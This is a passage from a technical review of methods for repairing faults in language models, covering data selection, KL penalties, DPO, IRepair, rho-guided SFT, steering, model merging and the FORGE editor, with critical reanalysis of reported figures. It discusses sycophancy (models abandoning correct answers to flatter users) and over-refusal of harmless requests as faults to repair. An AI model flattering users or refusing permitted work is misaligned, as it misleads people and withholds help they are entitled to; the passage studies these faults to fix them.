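On Pythia, DAPT with the penalty scored 238 per cent by this measure when trained on a random half of the data. That figure exaggerates a modest repair. The random half lowered toxicity from 39.0 to 31.7, but the full data lowered it only to 35.9, and the measure divides by that small drop.

With DPO, it hardly mattered which half of the data was used, but using only half made the repair weaker. On Pythia, toxicity was 12.2 with all the pairs and between 19.0 and 19.8 with every selected half. On GPT-2 XL, subsets of 30 to 90 per cent all achieved less than half the repair that the full data did. The last tenth of the data can hardly account for the remaining repair. The full-data runs also had a perplexity of 44.8 on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, compared with about 29 for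 the halves. Something in the full-data runs evidently changed the model much more, so comparing them with the subset runs doesn't cleanly measure the value of more data.

Selection can also take more time than it saves. Random choice took 0.1 seconds and SAPS took at most about ten. CCS took 13,226 seconds to choose the examples for IRepair on GPT-2 Large, while training on the whole set took 4,485. A repairer who needs to save time could reasonably start with a random half, but should expect a weaker repair in most cases.

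A firm that caused the fault through its own fine-tuning can instead look for the training examples to blame. Shubham, Sharma and colleagues, in *Enhancing Trustworthiness of Fine-Tuned LLMs via Regularized Subset Selection*, trace failures in truthfulness, stereotyping and machine ethics back to particular examples. Many of these may be near-copies of one another, so they select a small, varied subset with a determinantal point process. In its basic form, this makes the chance of picking a set proportional to the determinant of its similarity matrix. For two examples with similarity $s$, that is

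$$\det\begin{pmatrix}1&s\\s&1\end{pmatrix}=1-s^2$$

which is 0.99 when $s=0.1$ but only 0.19 when $s=0.9$, so the process seldom picks two near-copies together.

They then reverse the usual direction of training, moving the weights to raise the error on the selected examples. Their framework, the proximal Bregman response function, also keeps the model close to its current state. They report improvements of up to 21 per cent on the trustworthiness measures, with perplexity on the firm's own task changing by at most 1 per cent. In an earlier version, *Trust, But Attribute*, the best improvement was 19 per cent and the repair took seconds. Both improvement figures are best cases across several models and measures. The method needs the data that caused the fault, which a firm that downloaded a faulty model rarely has.

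### Adding terms to the loss

A penalty can hold the model's other predictions in place during training. In the version of IRepair with a penalty, Imtiaz and colleagues lower

$$L=\alpha L_{\text{repair}}+\text{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_0)$$

The first term is the ordinary SFT loss on the wanted answers. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's token probabilities on ordinary text have moved from those of the original model, $p_0$. Suppose the original gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each. A shift to 0.6 and 0.4 gives a divergence of 0.02, and a shift to 0.9 and 0.1 gives 0.37, so the penalty grows faster than the size of the shift.

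Imtiaz and colleagues had each model generate about 15,000 texts to serve as ordinary text, and discarded the 1.2 per cent that were toxic. Using the model's own text makes the penalty practical for downloaded models, because the repairer doesn't need the original training data.

Li and Wang tested the penalty by adding it to DAPT. The table shows the sum of the two perplexities they measured, on Wikipedia text and on LAMBADA. All the repairs used the full data.

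| Model | Toxicity, DAPT | Toxicity, with penalty | Perplexity, unrepaired | Perplexity, DAPT | Perplexity, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 28.2 | 30.9 | 51.8 | 89.0 | 65.6 |
| GPT-2 XL | 12.8 | 14.9 | 47.4 | 71.5 | 58.2 |
| GPT-Neo | 32.1 | 32.0 | 40.4 | 67.5 | 49.1 |
| Pythia | 33.8 | 35.9 | 32.7 | 48.8 | 37.3 |

The penalty prevented 55 to 71 per cent of the rise in perplexity, and toxicity was at most 2.7 points worse. This is one of the better-supported restrictions because the pattern held on four models, though perplexity does not detect many kinds of damage.

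DPO changes the loss in another way, by training on the difference between a good answer $y^+$ and a bad one $y^-$:

$$L=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{p_0(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{p_0(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss responds to the gap. The loss falls when the ratio of the good answer's probability to the bad one's rises relative to the original model. This can happen even when both answers become less probable, as long as the bad one's probability falls by a larger factor. DPO can therefore teach a model to avoid an answer without making it more likely to write the intended replacement.

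A repairer who has no good answers can train on bad ones alone. Lu et al., in *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses*, need only a small set of unsafe answers, which the faulty model can write itself. Their loss uses the earth mover's distance, the least effort needed to turn one distribution into another. Training increases the model's distance from the unsafe answers. This distance is based on meaning, so swapping in a synonym increases it only slightly. The unsafe answers don't specify what the model should say instead. Lu et al. also examine over-alignment and possible damage to the model's language when training uses contrasting examples.

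### The hinge term in rho-guided SFT

Rho-guided SFT, the variant Sanchez developed for his toolkit, combines ordinary SFT with pairs of better and worse texts. *rho-eval v2.2* describes the added term as a contrastive loss with a hinge, a margin $\gamma$ of 0.1 and a weight $\lambda$. With $c(x)$ for the mean log-probability of a text, the standard loss that fits this description is

$$L=L_{\text{SFT}}+\lambda\max\bigl(0,\;\gamma-[c(x^+)-c(x^-)]\bigr)$$

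averaged over the pairs. The description doesn't specify the measure of confidence, so $c$ could also be an average probability.

In the Canberra example, the true sentence scored 0.18 higher than the false one. That lead exceeds the margin of 0.1, so the hinge is zero and the pair has no effect on training. If the lead were only 0.04, the hinge would be 0.06, which adds 0.03 to the loss at $\lambda=0.5$. Training would then push the two texts apart until the lead reached the margin. In a sentence twice as long, the original lead would shrink to 0.09, so the pair would still affect training. How much training a fact receives therefore depends partly on sentence length.

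Sanchez reports that the bias score fell by 0.011 with a margin of zero and rose by 0.034 with a margin of 0.1. He says the margin keeps the loss from pushing texts too far apart. In the standard formula, the margin has the opposite effect, because at $\gamma=0$ the loss stops pushing once the true text scores as high as the other, and a larger $\gamma$ makes it continue. His explanation would make sense if the run without a margin had no hinge and pushed the texts apart indefinitely. Otherwise, either his formula differs from the standard one or the explanation is wrong.

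### What the ablation establishes

Sanchez compared four training conditions on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: SFT alone, the hinge term alone, both together, and a control with shuffled pairs. The refusal score fell by 0.084 with the hinge alone and rose by 0.014 with both terms. He concludes that SFT protects the refusals the model learned in safety training. This is plausible, because the hinge only rewards a difference between two texts, while SFT trains the model to reproduce complete answers.

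It's unclear which items the refusal scores come from. *rho-eval v2.2* lists no refusal probes, and the sets it lists already add up to the advertised 1,106. *rho-eval v2.6.0* has 150 refusal probes. If the scores are shares of those 150, the fall is about 13 probes and the rise is two. Version 2.2 also gives no result for the shuffled pairs. That result could show whether it matters how the better and worse texts are paired.

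Compared with SFT alone, Sanchez reports effect sizes of 10.8 for toxicity and 13.7 for bias. In most research, an effect size of 1 is already large. The usual formula is

$$d=\frac{m_1-m_2}{s}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two average scores and $s$ is a standard deviation. Here $s$ measures how much a score changes when Sanchez repeats the training with another random seed. That variation is tiny. For refusal, the fall of 0.084 has a $d$ of −8.4, so $s$ is 0.01.

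The calculation leaves out variation between test items. A score of about 0.8 on 300 bias questions has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{300}}\approx0.023$$

from the choice of questions alone. The rise of 0.034 in the bias score would be about ten questions out of 300. A $d$ of 13.7 shows that the difference from SFT recurs when Sanchez retrains the model and asks the same questions. It doesn't show that the difference is large, or that it would be similar on other questions.

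The number of seeds is also uncertain. Sanchez reports five seeds and a p-value of 0.0005 for refusal. In an ordinary t-test with $n$ seeds per group, $t=d\sqrt{n/2}$, so a $d$ of 8.4 gives that p-value with three seeds per group. With five, the p-value would be about one in a million. The toolkit's example commands for these experiments use two or three seeds, so the figure of five may not apply to every comparison.

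The toxicity result is harder to interpret. The score starts at 0.145, falls to −0.003 after SFT, and reaches 1.137 with the hinge at $\lambda=0.5$. Sanchez says SFT "inverts" the model's ability to distinguish toxic text, but −0.003 is practically zero, so "erases" would be more accurate.

The 1.137 is too high to be a correlation, and it can't be a change in one either, because adding it to 0.145 or −0.003 gives more than 1. If it is a difference in log-probability, it would be on a different scale from the toxicity score of 0.521 that the same model has elsewhere in the release, which would explain why the two numbers differ. But the hinge loss stops increasing a pair's lead once it reaches 0.1, so an average lead of 1.137 would be surprisingly large. The audit also scores the same kind of pair that the hinge loss trains on, so even a real gain needs confirming with a different kind of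 test.

Independent research doesn't support the broader claim that SFT ruins a model's confidence. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that SFT made confidence a better guide to whether an answer was correct. On average, the chance that a correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 0.806 to 0.879. In the same study, reinforcement learning and DPO made models overconfident. The study measured confidence in answers to tasks, while Sanchez compares toxic and harmless statements, so both results could be right.

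The training data may matter more than the method. Wang, Shi and colleagues found in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* that training on examples that match what a model already knows makes it overconfident, while training on new knowledge improves calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. Repairs for sycophancy risk causing this overconfidence because their examples often have the model defend facts it already knows. A repairer should therefore check whether the model has also become more confident in its wrong answers.

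### Training one layer at a time

IRepair limits each training step to one layer, and chooses that layer again at every step:

1. Take a batch of toxic continuations and compute the gradient of the error for every weight.
2. Combine the gradients $g_i$ in each layer into one number, $\sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2}$, and pick the layer where it is largest.
3. Train only that layer on harmless continuations of the same prompts, with or without the penalty on ordinary text.
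4. Move on to the next batch and choose again.

Imtiaz and colleagues tested it on GPT-2 Large, GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo, using 1,199 prompts that reliably provoke toxic text. The table shows the averages, with perplexity measured on Wikipedia text.

| Method | Toxicity | Perplexity | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired | 43.6 | 17.1 | |
| DAPT | 27.8 | 22.3 | $1\times10^{-6}$ |
| DAPT with penalty | 19.0 | 19.8 | $5\times10^{-6}$ |
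| DPO | 16.7 | 20.6 | $1\times10^{-6}$ |
| IRepair | 8.0 | 18.6 | $2\times10^{-5}$ |
| IRepair with penalty | 4.9 | 19.0 | $5\times10^{-5}$ |

IRepair removed more toxicity with less damage, but its learning rates were 20 and 50 times higher than DPO's. Imtiaz and colleagues tuned the rate for each method on a small development set. They argue that a model tolerates faster training when most of it is frozen at each step. If that holds, it is an advantage, but results at a single rate per method don't show what DPO could achieve with a different balance between repair and damage. They also used one random seed throughout. On GPT-2 XL, IRepair with the penalty took about twice as long as DPO.

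To test the choice of layer, they compared the full method with two variants. One variant trains a single layer, the most sensitive one before the repair. The other picks the least sensitive layer at every step. These are the toxicity scores with the penalty:

| Layer trained | GPT-2 Large | GPT-2 XL | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unrepaired) | 41.5 | 48.2 | 40.9 |
| Most sensitive, chosen at each step | 5.1 | 4.7 | 4.9 |
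| Most sensitive, chosen once | 39.0 | 4.3 | 40.6 |
| Least sensitive, chosen at each step | 42.1 | 47.3 | 40.9 |

Fine-tuning a fixed layer worked only on GPT-2 XL. There, the most sensitive layer was about 28 per cent more sensitive than the next. The gap was 8 per cent in GPT-2 Large and 6.5 per cent in GPT-Neo. Imtiaz and colleagues conclude that the fault is more concentrated in GPT-2 XL, so fine-tuning one layer is enough.

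On GPT-Neo, though, the failed variants barely changed the model. Perplexity rose from 14.6 to 14.9 with the fixed layer and to 15.0 with the least sensitive layers, compared with 16.5 with the full method. The failed runs may have stopped too early to repair anything in any layer. A variant that trains a random layer at each step would also help, by separating the benefit of finding sensitive layers from that of spreading the training over many layers.

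Li and Wang ran IRepair and DPO again, using all the repair pairs, and added a model that Imtiaz and colleagues hadn't tested, Pythia. Toxicity came out as follows:

| Method | GPT-2 Large | GPT-2 XL | GPT-Neo | Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired | 41.9 | 44.8 | 39.7 | 39.0 |
| DPO | 30.6 | 27.0 | 23.5 | 12.2 |
| IRepair | 19.2 | 15.3 | 20.8 | 18.8 |
| IRepair with penalty | 14.8 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 24.1 |

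IRepair again did better on the three original models. On Pythia, DPO left about half as much toxicity as IRepair with the penalty, and the summed perplexities were close, at 41.0 for DPO and 39.8 for IRepair. Pythia is the largest of the four models and IRepair had not been tried on it before, so the result weakens the case for using IRepair on the larger chat models that firms now deploy. But the margins on Pythia are wide, at ±5.3 for DPO and ±11.2 for IRepair with the penalty.

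### Training selected heads or protecting strong directions

Pinpoint tuning, introduced in *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (2024), targets sycophancy, specifically a model's tendency to abandon a correct answer when the user challenges it. The method first finds the few components that strongly affect this behaviour, mainly attention heads and less than 5 per cent of the total. It then fine-tunes only those and freezes the rest. The paper reported less sycophancy than after ordinary supervised fine-tuning, with little or no loss of general ability.

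Pinpoint tuning chooses its components before training, as the fixed variant of IRepair does. That variant failed on two of three models, although those tests were on toxicity and used whole layers. The comparison between pinpoint tuning and ordinary SFT also can't show whether the search for components was needed.

Rotation-preserving SFT lets every weight move but discourages changes in the strongest directions of each matrix. Jin and colleagues take the SVD of the original weights and penalise drift in the block formed by the top $k$ singular vectors. If $U_k$ and $V_k$ contain those vectors, such a penalty can take the form

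$$\left\|U_k^{\top}(W'-W)V_k\right\|^2$$

For the earlier two-by-two matrix with singular values 4 and 2, protecting one direction means protecting the response to the input (1, 1). Adding 0.1 to every entry strengthens that response and incurs a penalty of 0.04. Adding 0.1 on the diagonal and subtracting 0.1 elsewhere changes only the response to (1, −1), so the penalty is zero.

Jin and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen models on OpenR1-Math, a set of mathematics problems. The penalty gave a better balance between mathematics and other subjects than plain supervised fine-tuning or two methods that reweight the training examples. The models trained with the penalty were also good starting points for reinforcement learning.

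The models in that experiment were taught a skill, so it doesn't show whether the method can remove a fault. A habit as general as flattery could well depend on the strong directions that the penalty protects, since these affect many answers, and the penalty would then hinder the repair. The penalty also leaves weaker directions free to change, and some of them may hold knowledge that the repairer wants to keep. Both risks need testing on a real fault before anyone relies on the method for repair.

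### Comparisons on equal terms

These methods have been compared broadly only for toxicity. Li and Wang tested data selection, the penalty on ordinary text, DPO and IRepair on the same models, with the same repair data and prompts. But their half-data runs usually involved less training than their full-data runs, so it is hard to separate the effect of choosing examples from that of stopping sooner.

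The other methods have had narrower tests, and the results can't be used to rank them against one another. Sanchez compared rho-guided SFT with its own components, but not with DPO, the method most similar to it, or with SFT plus a penalty on ordinary text. The 2024 work on pinpoint tuning compared it with ordinary SFT on sycophancy, but not with IRepair, which came later. Jin and colleagues compared their penalty with other ways of learning mathematics. Shubham and colleagues repaired damage caused by fine-tuning rather than a fault in a downloaded model.

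A fair comparison would run each method at several learning rates on the same fault and plot how much of the fault remains against the side effects. The best method would leave the least of the fault at the same level of side effects. Tuning each method to a single setting isn't enough, because one method may remove more of the fault simply by causing more side effects.

Until someone does this for sycophancy or bias in a modern chat model, a repairer could start with a low learning rate, all the repair pairs and a penalty on text the model has written itself. None of these requires knowing where in the model the fault lies. If the fault remains, a reasonable next step is to choose layers as IRepair does and compare the result with a run on randomly chosen layers, to check that the choice helps.

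## What does the full sequence achieve, and does fixing one fault change others?

The effect of a complete *rho-surgery* run is unknown, because none of the toolkit's release pages gives scores from before and after such a run. Sanchez's experiments with separate techniques suggest that changing sycophancy can also change bias, but the direction differed between experiments.

### A run from start to finish

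The repair takes one command in *rho-eval v2.6.0*. Sanchez's example command specifies the model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and an output folder, but not a fault to repair or a behaviour to protect.

The first audit gives each behaviour a score and a status of pass, warn or fail. The documentation doesn't specify whether these scores determine which examples the model trains on or only serve as a baseline. LoRA training starts from the truncated model, so the small set of weights it adds has to correct the fault and compensate for any damage from the truncation.

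The repaired model ends up in a subfolder of the chosen folder. A second command, *rho-benchmark*, compares it with the original on the eight behaviours and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions. Each question has several true answers $T$ and several false ones $F$, and the score, called MC2, is the true answers' share of the total probability:

$$\text{MC2}=\frac{\sum_{a\in T}p(a)}{\sum_{a\in T}p(a)+\sum_{a\in F}p(a)}$$

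If the true answers have a total probability of 0.03 and the false ones 0.07, the model scores 0.3. Like the audit, this test uses the probabilities of given texts, so the comparison includes nothing the model wrote. The toolkit can also print the differences between two audits as a coloured table.

Sanchez refers readers to his eight papers for experimental details. Their titles mention single steps, such as CF90 and rho-guided SFT, or related subjects, such as how behaviours emerge in small models, but not the full sequence. Searches found no published model repaired with the command.

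The closest thing to a result is the layer-freezing experiment in *rho-eval v2.2*, which combined truncation with LoRA training. With 75 per cent of the layers frozen, as in CF90, Qwen still gave the sycophantic answer on 128 of 150 questions, four fewer than before. But Sanchez calls that training "recovery", which suggests that he meant it to undo compression damage, not to reduce sycophancy. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what *rho-surgery* can do.

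### A test of whether compression contributes

If a repaired model scores better, the improvement could come from the training alone. To find out, a tester needs four versions of the model. The scores in this example are invented:

| | Without tuning | With tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Without compression | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| With compression | 0.11 | 0.43 |

Here compression costs 0.01 by itself but adds 0.03 when tuning follows. With $y_{ct}$ for the score, where $c$ and $t$ are 1 if the model had compression and tuning and 0 if not, the interaction between the two steps is

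$$I=(y_{11}-y_{01})-(y_{10}-y_{00})$$

which is 0.04 in the example. The interaction deserves its own measurement, because changes can combine in ways that separate tests don't reveal, as OpenAI suspects they did in its GPT-4o update.

The two tuned versions need the same examples, frozen layers, learning rate, number of steps and random seeds. Truncation involves no randomness, so the untuned versions need only one run each. All four versions need the same audit, preferably with some written answers added.

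The number of seeds depends on how much the scores vary. Sanchez reports a standard deviation of 0.039 for the factual score after rho-guided SFT and 0.105 after plain SFT, apparently between seeds. With $n$ seeds per version, the standard error of the difference between the two tuned versions is

$$s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

For $s=0.039$ and five seeds, the standard error is 0.025. Truncation alone lowered the model's score on 20 general facts by only 0.021, so five seeds would probably be too few to detect an effect of that size. About 30 seeds per version, or 60 training runs in total, would reduce the standard error to 0.01. Sanchez reports that eight runs took 22 hours on an ordinary processor and that Apple's chips are about ten times faster. At that speed, 60 similar runs would take less than a day.

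Sanchez's documentation lists no such experiment, and searches found no outside test of the command. He compressed every model he trained in his layer-freezing experiment, and the conditions he lists for his fine-tuning ablation don't include compression. The results can't simply be combined, because the experiments used different training and partly different probes.

Noël's *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon* also gives reason to doubt that this kind of compression helps against sycophancy. The study covered 11 open models with 1 to 14 billion weights. In ten of them, the strongest singular directions of a single MLP matrix controlled the behaviour. Shrinking the dominant direction steadily lowered the rate of sycophantic answers in a forced choice, and amplifying it induced sycophancy.

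CF90 does close to the opposite, since it leaves MLP matrices alone and drops only the weakest directions elsewhere. In the earlier two-by-two example, with singular values of 4 and 2, CF90 would remove the 2, whereas Noël's method would reduce the 4. Noël's result does not fit well with the search that found mostly attention heads behind sycophancy in Qwen, so the location of the fault is still in dispute. If he is right, though, the compression step does not change the source of the fault.

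Truncating the fine-tuning update can reduce a different kind of fault. In *Shortcuts in the Tail*, Sun and Troitskii removed the smaller parts of such updates in three instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. They wanted the models to rely less on shortcuts, patterns that predict the right label in the training data but fail for under-represented groups. The gap for those groups narrowed on all four classification benchmarks, by up to a factor of five, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. But they truncated after fine-tuning and reduced a fault that fine-tuning had introduced. A fuller test of *rho-surgery* could add a fifth version in which the truncation comes last and affects only the update.

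### The trade-off at layer 17

Sanchez's steering experiments provide the most detailed evidence on how the behaviours change together. He built a vector for each behaviour from the audit's probes, multiplied it by a strength between −4 and +4, and added it to the activations at one layer. On Qwen he tried six layers and eight strengths, or 48 settings per behaviour. Only layer 17 had a large effect on sycophancy; at the other five layers, the score never rose above 0.187.

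He then tried to protect the bias score by adding a second vector at layer 14, and repeated some of the work on two other models. A higher score is better in both columns.

| Model and steering | Sycophancy | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, unsteered | 0.120 | 0.773 |
| Layer 17 at +4 | 0.413 | 0.543 |
| Layer 17 at −4 | 0.193 | 0.337 |
| Layer 17 at +4, layer 14 at −2 | 0.413 | 0.407 |
| Layer 17 at +2, layer 14 at −4 | 0.213 | 0.687 |
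| Mistral, unsteered | 0.133 | 0.797 |
| Qwen's +2 and −4 mix at matching depths | 0.093 | 0.493 |
| Layer 14 at +4 | 0.147 | 0.460 |
| Llama, unsteered | 0.047 | 0.897 |
| Layer 12 | 0.120 | 0.813 |
| Layer 14 | 0.133 | 0.487 |

In the strongest single-vector setting, Qwen gave the wanted answer on 44 more sycophancy questions but on 69 fewer bias questions. None of the nine combinations of two vectors reached Sanchez's targets of 0.35 for sycophancy and 0.70 for bias. Across those nine, he calculates that each 0.1 gain in the sycophancy score came with a 0.137 drop in the bias score, and he concludes that the trade-off is "structural, not tunable".

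Sanchez's figures don't support a fixed ratio between the loss in bias score and the gain in sycophancy score. The layer 17 vector alone lowered the bias score by only 0.078 for each 0.1 gained in the sycophancy score. Adding the protective vector left the sycophancy score at 0.413 but lowered the bias score from 0.543 to 0.407, so at that strength it seems to have done harm. Sanchez reports that the trade-off is 3.4 times as steep for Llama as for Qwen, but this comes from layer 14 alone. At layer 12, Llama's bias score fell by 0.083 for a sycophancy gain of 0.073, a smaller loss relative to the gain than Qwen's in the combined tests.

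The failure on Mistral is clearer. Sanchez writes that the recipe that tripled Qwen's resistance made Mistral more sycophantic, but he transferred the milder mix, which had raised Qwen's score only to 0.213. He also tried strength +4 on every second layer of Mistral from 10 to 30. The best gain was 0.013, or two questions out of 150, and the bias score collapsed with it.

Part of the effect on Qwen may simply be damage to the model. A model that guessed between two answers would score about 0.5 on the sycophancy questions, far above the 0.120 Qwen scored before steering. If steering made Qwen guess on 77 per cent of all probes and changed nothing else, its sycophancy score would be 0.41. Its bias score would be 0.56 if each question had two answers, or 0.43 if it had three. The measured bias scores of 0.543 and 0.407 are close to these. Reversing the vector also raised the sycophancy score,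 from 0.120 to 0.193, whereas reversing a vector that specifically controlled sycophancy should have lowered it.

The factual score counts somewhat against this explanation, because it stayed at or above 0.454 in all the combined tests, compared with 0.474 without steering. But that score probably measures whether the model ranks statements in a similar order, which a damaged model may still do. A better check would be to give the steered model two-option questions with a clear right answer and no user opinion. If it does badly on those, it has lost ability rather than become more independent.

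Llama showed a similar pattern when Sanchez steered it along a single factual direction at layer 8. He reports a sycophancy change of +0.220 and a bias change of −0.257, and treats both as contamination. But the sycophancy score is a share of questions and started at 0.047, so it could not have fallen by 0.220 and must have risen. A higher score means fewer sycophantic answers, so the factual direction reduced them more than any setting in Sanchez's sycophancy sweep of that model. Guessing would also have raised the sycophancy score and lowered the bias score.

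Sanchez offers a geometric measurement as evidence of shared machinery, but the measured overlap is slight at most and can't explain such large losses in bias. He describes each behaviour in Llama by a small set of directions in the activations and calculates the angle between the sets, where 90 degrees means no overlap. Bias and sycophancy were 81 to 85 degrees apart, and other pairs 83 to 87. If these are the smallest angles between ten-dimensional sets, chance alone would produce about 85 degrees in Llama's 4,096 dimensions.

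### Merged models

Sanchez also audited models that other people had made by merging, which combines the weights of two models into one. Mixing Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a programming model gave these scores:

| Merge method | Factual | Sycophancy | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 0.474 | 0.120 | 0.773 |
| Linear | 0.710 | 0.380 | 0.377 |
| SLERP | 0.517 | 0.140 | 0.613 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.626 | 0.347 | 0.443 |
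| TIES | 0.546 | 0.280 | 0.363 |
| DARE-TIES | 0.612 | 0.007 | 0.203 |

Four of the five merges raised the sycophancy score and lowered the bias score, as steering did. The fifth, DARE-TIES, lowered both, so the two scores don't always move in opposite directions.

On Mistral, three merges apparently improved the bias score from 0.407 to between 0.927 and 0.940, with little change in sycophancy. The comparison is doubtful because the merges contain an instruction-tuned model, while the baseline scores are identical to those Sanchez lists for Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model. An instruction-tuned Mistral scores 0.797 in the same release without any merging, so much of the improvement may come from instruction tuning.

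### Does repairing sycophancy also repair bias?

In *rho-eval v2.3.0*, Sanchez claims that repairing sycophancy with rho-guided SFT also improves bias across several demographic categories. *rho-eval v2.5.0* adds that the transfer doesn't work in reverse and depends on model size, with no transfer at 3 million weights but some at 5 million and 7 million. None of these claims comes with a score. These small models have about a thousandth as many weights as the Qwen model in the steering experiments, and three sizes are too few to establish a threshold.

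The difference in method could explain why steering lowered the bias score while fine-tuning is supposed to raise it. A steering vector meant to stop flattery acts on every prompt, so it also affects how the model reads a story about a grandfather and a computer. Fine-tuning can teach the model to answer differently only when a user has stated an opinion, without changing how it reads stories. Fine-tuning can also spread the change over many layers. The steering results therefore don't rule out a repair that improves both behaviours.

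A higher bias score after sycophancy training doesn't prove that reducing sycophancy caused the improvement. In two runs of Sanchez's layer-freezing experiment, the bias score rose clearly while the sycophancy score fell slightly, so something in the training improved the answers to bias questions without reducing sycophancy. Those questions test reading comprehension, so almost any useful reading practice might help.

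Format may also play a part, because the new title of Sanchez's paper attributes the effect of contrasting pairs in pretraining to format, not behavioural knowledge. If the transfer results come from the same kind of training, a model trained on sycophancy pairs may do better on bias pairs because the two tasks share a format. A shared format wouldn't explain why the benefit runs in only one direction.

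The faults could still share a cause. Noël argues in *Belief Without Justification* that instruction tuning sets truthfulness against compliance in the same weights, so weakening compliance could make a model more truthful elsewhere. But this explanation is hard to apply to the bias stories, which contain no user opinion to comply with.

A direct test would be to train separate copies of one model on equal numbers of sycophancy pairs, bias pairs and unrelated pairs, then measure sycophancy and bias in each copy. Sanchez's claim holds only if the sycophancy pairs reduce bias more than the unrelated pairs do. The claim that the effect is one-way also requires the bias pairs to reduce bias without reducing sycophancy. If the bias pairs don't reduce bias, their failure to reduce sycophancy isn't evidence that the effect is one-way.

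### Side effects in independent research

Refusal and over-refusal are the most obvious behaviours to test together. A model that learns to decline more harmful requests may also start declining harmless ones that contain the same words, such as a question about how to kill a stuck computer process. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) argues that existing remedies for over-refusal rely on strong assumptions or give up some safety for helpfulness. Several assume that harmful and merely harmful-sounding requests are easy to separate in the model's activations, and they make the model worse when this is false. Surgical, a method that requires no training, extracts a refusal vector for each kind of request and manipulates the activations directly, but it can lower the quality of the answers.

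Reducing bias can also make a model less truthful and less knowledgeable. Del Rio Chanona (2025) found both effects when testing existing debiasing methods on several benchmarks, and sometimes unintelligible output, particularly in smaller models. Del Rio Chanona instead proposes training on contrasting good and bad examples and adjusting the weight of the loss terms during training. This reportedly reduced toxicity and improved faithfulness at several model sizes. The result is consistent with Sanchez's view that contrastive training can avoid a trade-off, but it doesn't show that repairing one fault fixes another.

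Another way to limit side effects is to change where the training answers come from. Consistency training uses pairs of prompts that should get the same treatment, such as a question with and without the user's opinion. Earlier versions generated the target answers once, before training, and then used them for SFT. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, 2026) instead draw the training signal from the model as it changes. They target sycophancy, jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety training) and missing safety warnings together, and report little loss of general ability. But a repair can also damage other behaviour, as when Sanchez's hinge term, used alone, reduced refusal.

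An average over all behaviours can hide such losses. If a repair lowers the refusal score from 0.90 to 0.75 and raises the over-refusal score from 0.60 to 0.75, the average stays the same, but the model now complies with more harmful requests. A firm can avoid this by setting a separate limit for each behaviour before the repair and rejecting any version that crosses one.

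## Can each repair be checked before it is kept?

A repairer can change a model in small steps, test it after each step and undo any change that fails. This shows which change did harm, but only if the test measures that kind of harm. *Rho-surgery* instead re-tests only after making all its changes.

*FORGE* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a repair system for toxic and biased text built around this idea. Earlier repair methods with mathematical guarantees, such as NNRepair, PRDNN and WARP, worked mainly on classifiers. A classifier picks from a short list of labels and only one is right, so the goal of a repair can be written as an inequality in which the right label scores higher than the rest. Language models are harder to repair this way because a toxic sentence has no single right replacement and the model picks each token from tens of thousands. FORGE's main contribution is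 a way to turn a toxic continuation into inequalities that such methods can solve.

### How FORGE repairs a sentence

1. The model continues a prompt, always taking the most probable token.
2. A toxicity classifier scores the growing text from 0 to 1 after each token. The first score above 0.1 marks the onset.
3. The program takes the last five tokens up to the onset, leaves each one out in turn and scores the text again. If the full text scores 0.60, and leaving out one token brings it down to 0.15 while the others barely matter, that token is responsible.
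4. The program tries the 30 highest-scoring tokens in the responsible token's place. Those that still give a toxic text are candidates for suppression, and the others are acceptable. The acceptable token with the highest score becomes the target.
5. An editor calculates a small weight change that puts the target ahead of the leading toxic candidates.
6. The model writes the whole continuation again with the changed weights. If the toxicity score has risen by more than 0.02, the program undoes the change, adds the toxic token to a list and tries again.
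7. Otherwise it keeps the change and scans the rest of the text. It stops when nothing scores above 0.1, or when it reaches a limit such as 15 repairs per prompt.

The test in step 6 can catch a change that only moves the toxicity to a later word.

### One constraint in numbers

FORGE's first editor, adapted from WARP, changes the output matrix, the last matrix in the model. Each token $i$ has a row $W_i$ in this matrix, and its score is $W_i\cdot h$, where $h$ is the model's final internal vector at that position. The target has to lead each suppressed token by at least 0.1:

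$$(W_{\text{target}}-W_{\text{toxic}})\cdot h\ge 0.1$$

Suppose $h=(1,2)$, the target's row is (0.5, 0.2) and the toxic token's row is (0.6, 0.3). The target scores 0.9 and the toxic token 1.2, so the target has to gain 0.4 on the toxic token to lead by 0.1. The change with the smallest sum of squares moves the two rows to (0.54, 0.28) and (0.56, 0.22).

But a word that is an insult in one sentence may be correct in another. Suppose it is correct in a context with $h=(2,1)$. The change reverses the order of the two tokens there too, as the table shows. To prevent this, the editor adds a second inequality requiring the word to keep a lead of at least 0.1 in that context. The smallest change that meets both requirements gives the rows (0.5, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.2).

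| Context and token | Before | One constraint | Both constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic context: target | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Toxic context: toxic token | 1.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Harmless context: target | 1.20 | 1.36 | 1.30 |
| Harmless context: same word, now correct | 1.50 | 1.34 | 1.40 |

Minimising a sum of squares under linear inequalities is called quadratic programming. FORGE's real problems have several hundred inequalities, which protect the positions it has already repaired, in the same text or earlier texts, and the model's top choices on 50 neutral prompts about subjects such as weather and science.

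The real editor also limits the change to the four strongest output directions of the matrix, found by SVD. In Llama-3.2-1B, this leaves 8,192 numbers to choose instead of about 263 million. But the editor then can't change two rows alone, so each change shifts the scores of many tokens in any context where $h$ overlaps with that change.

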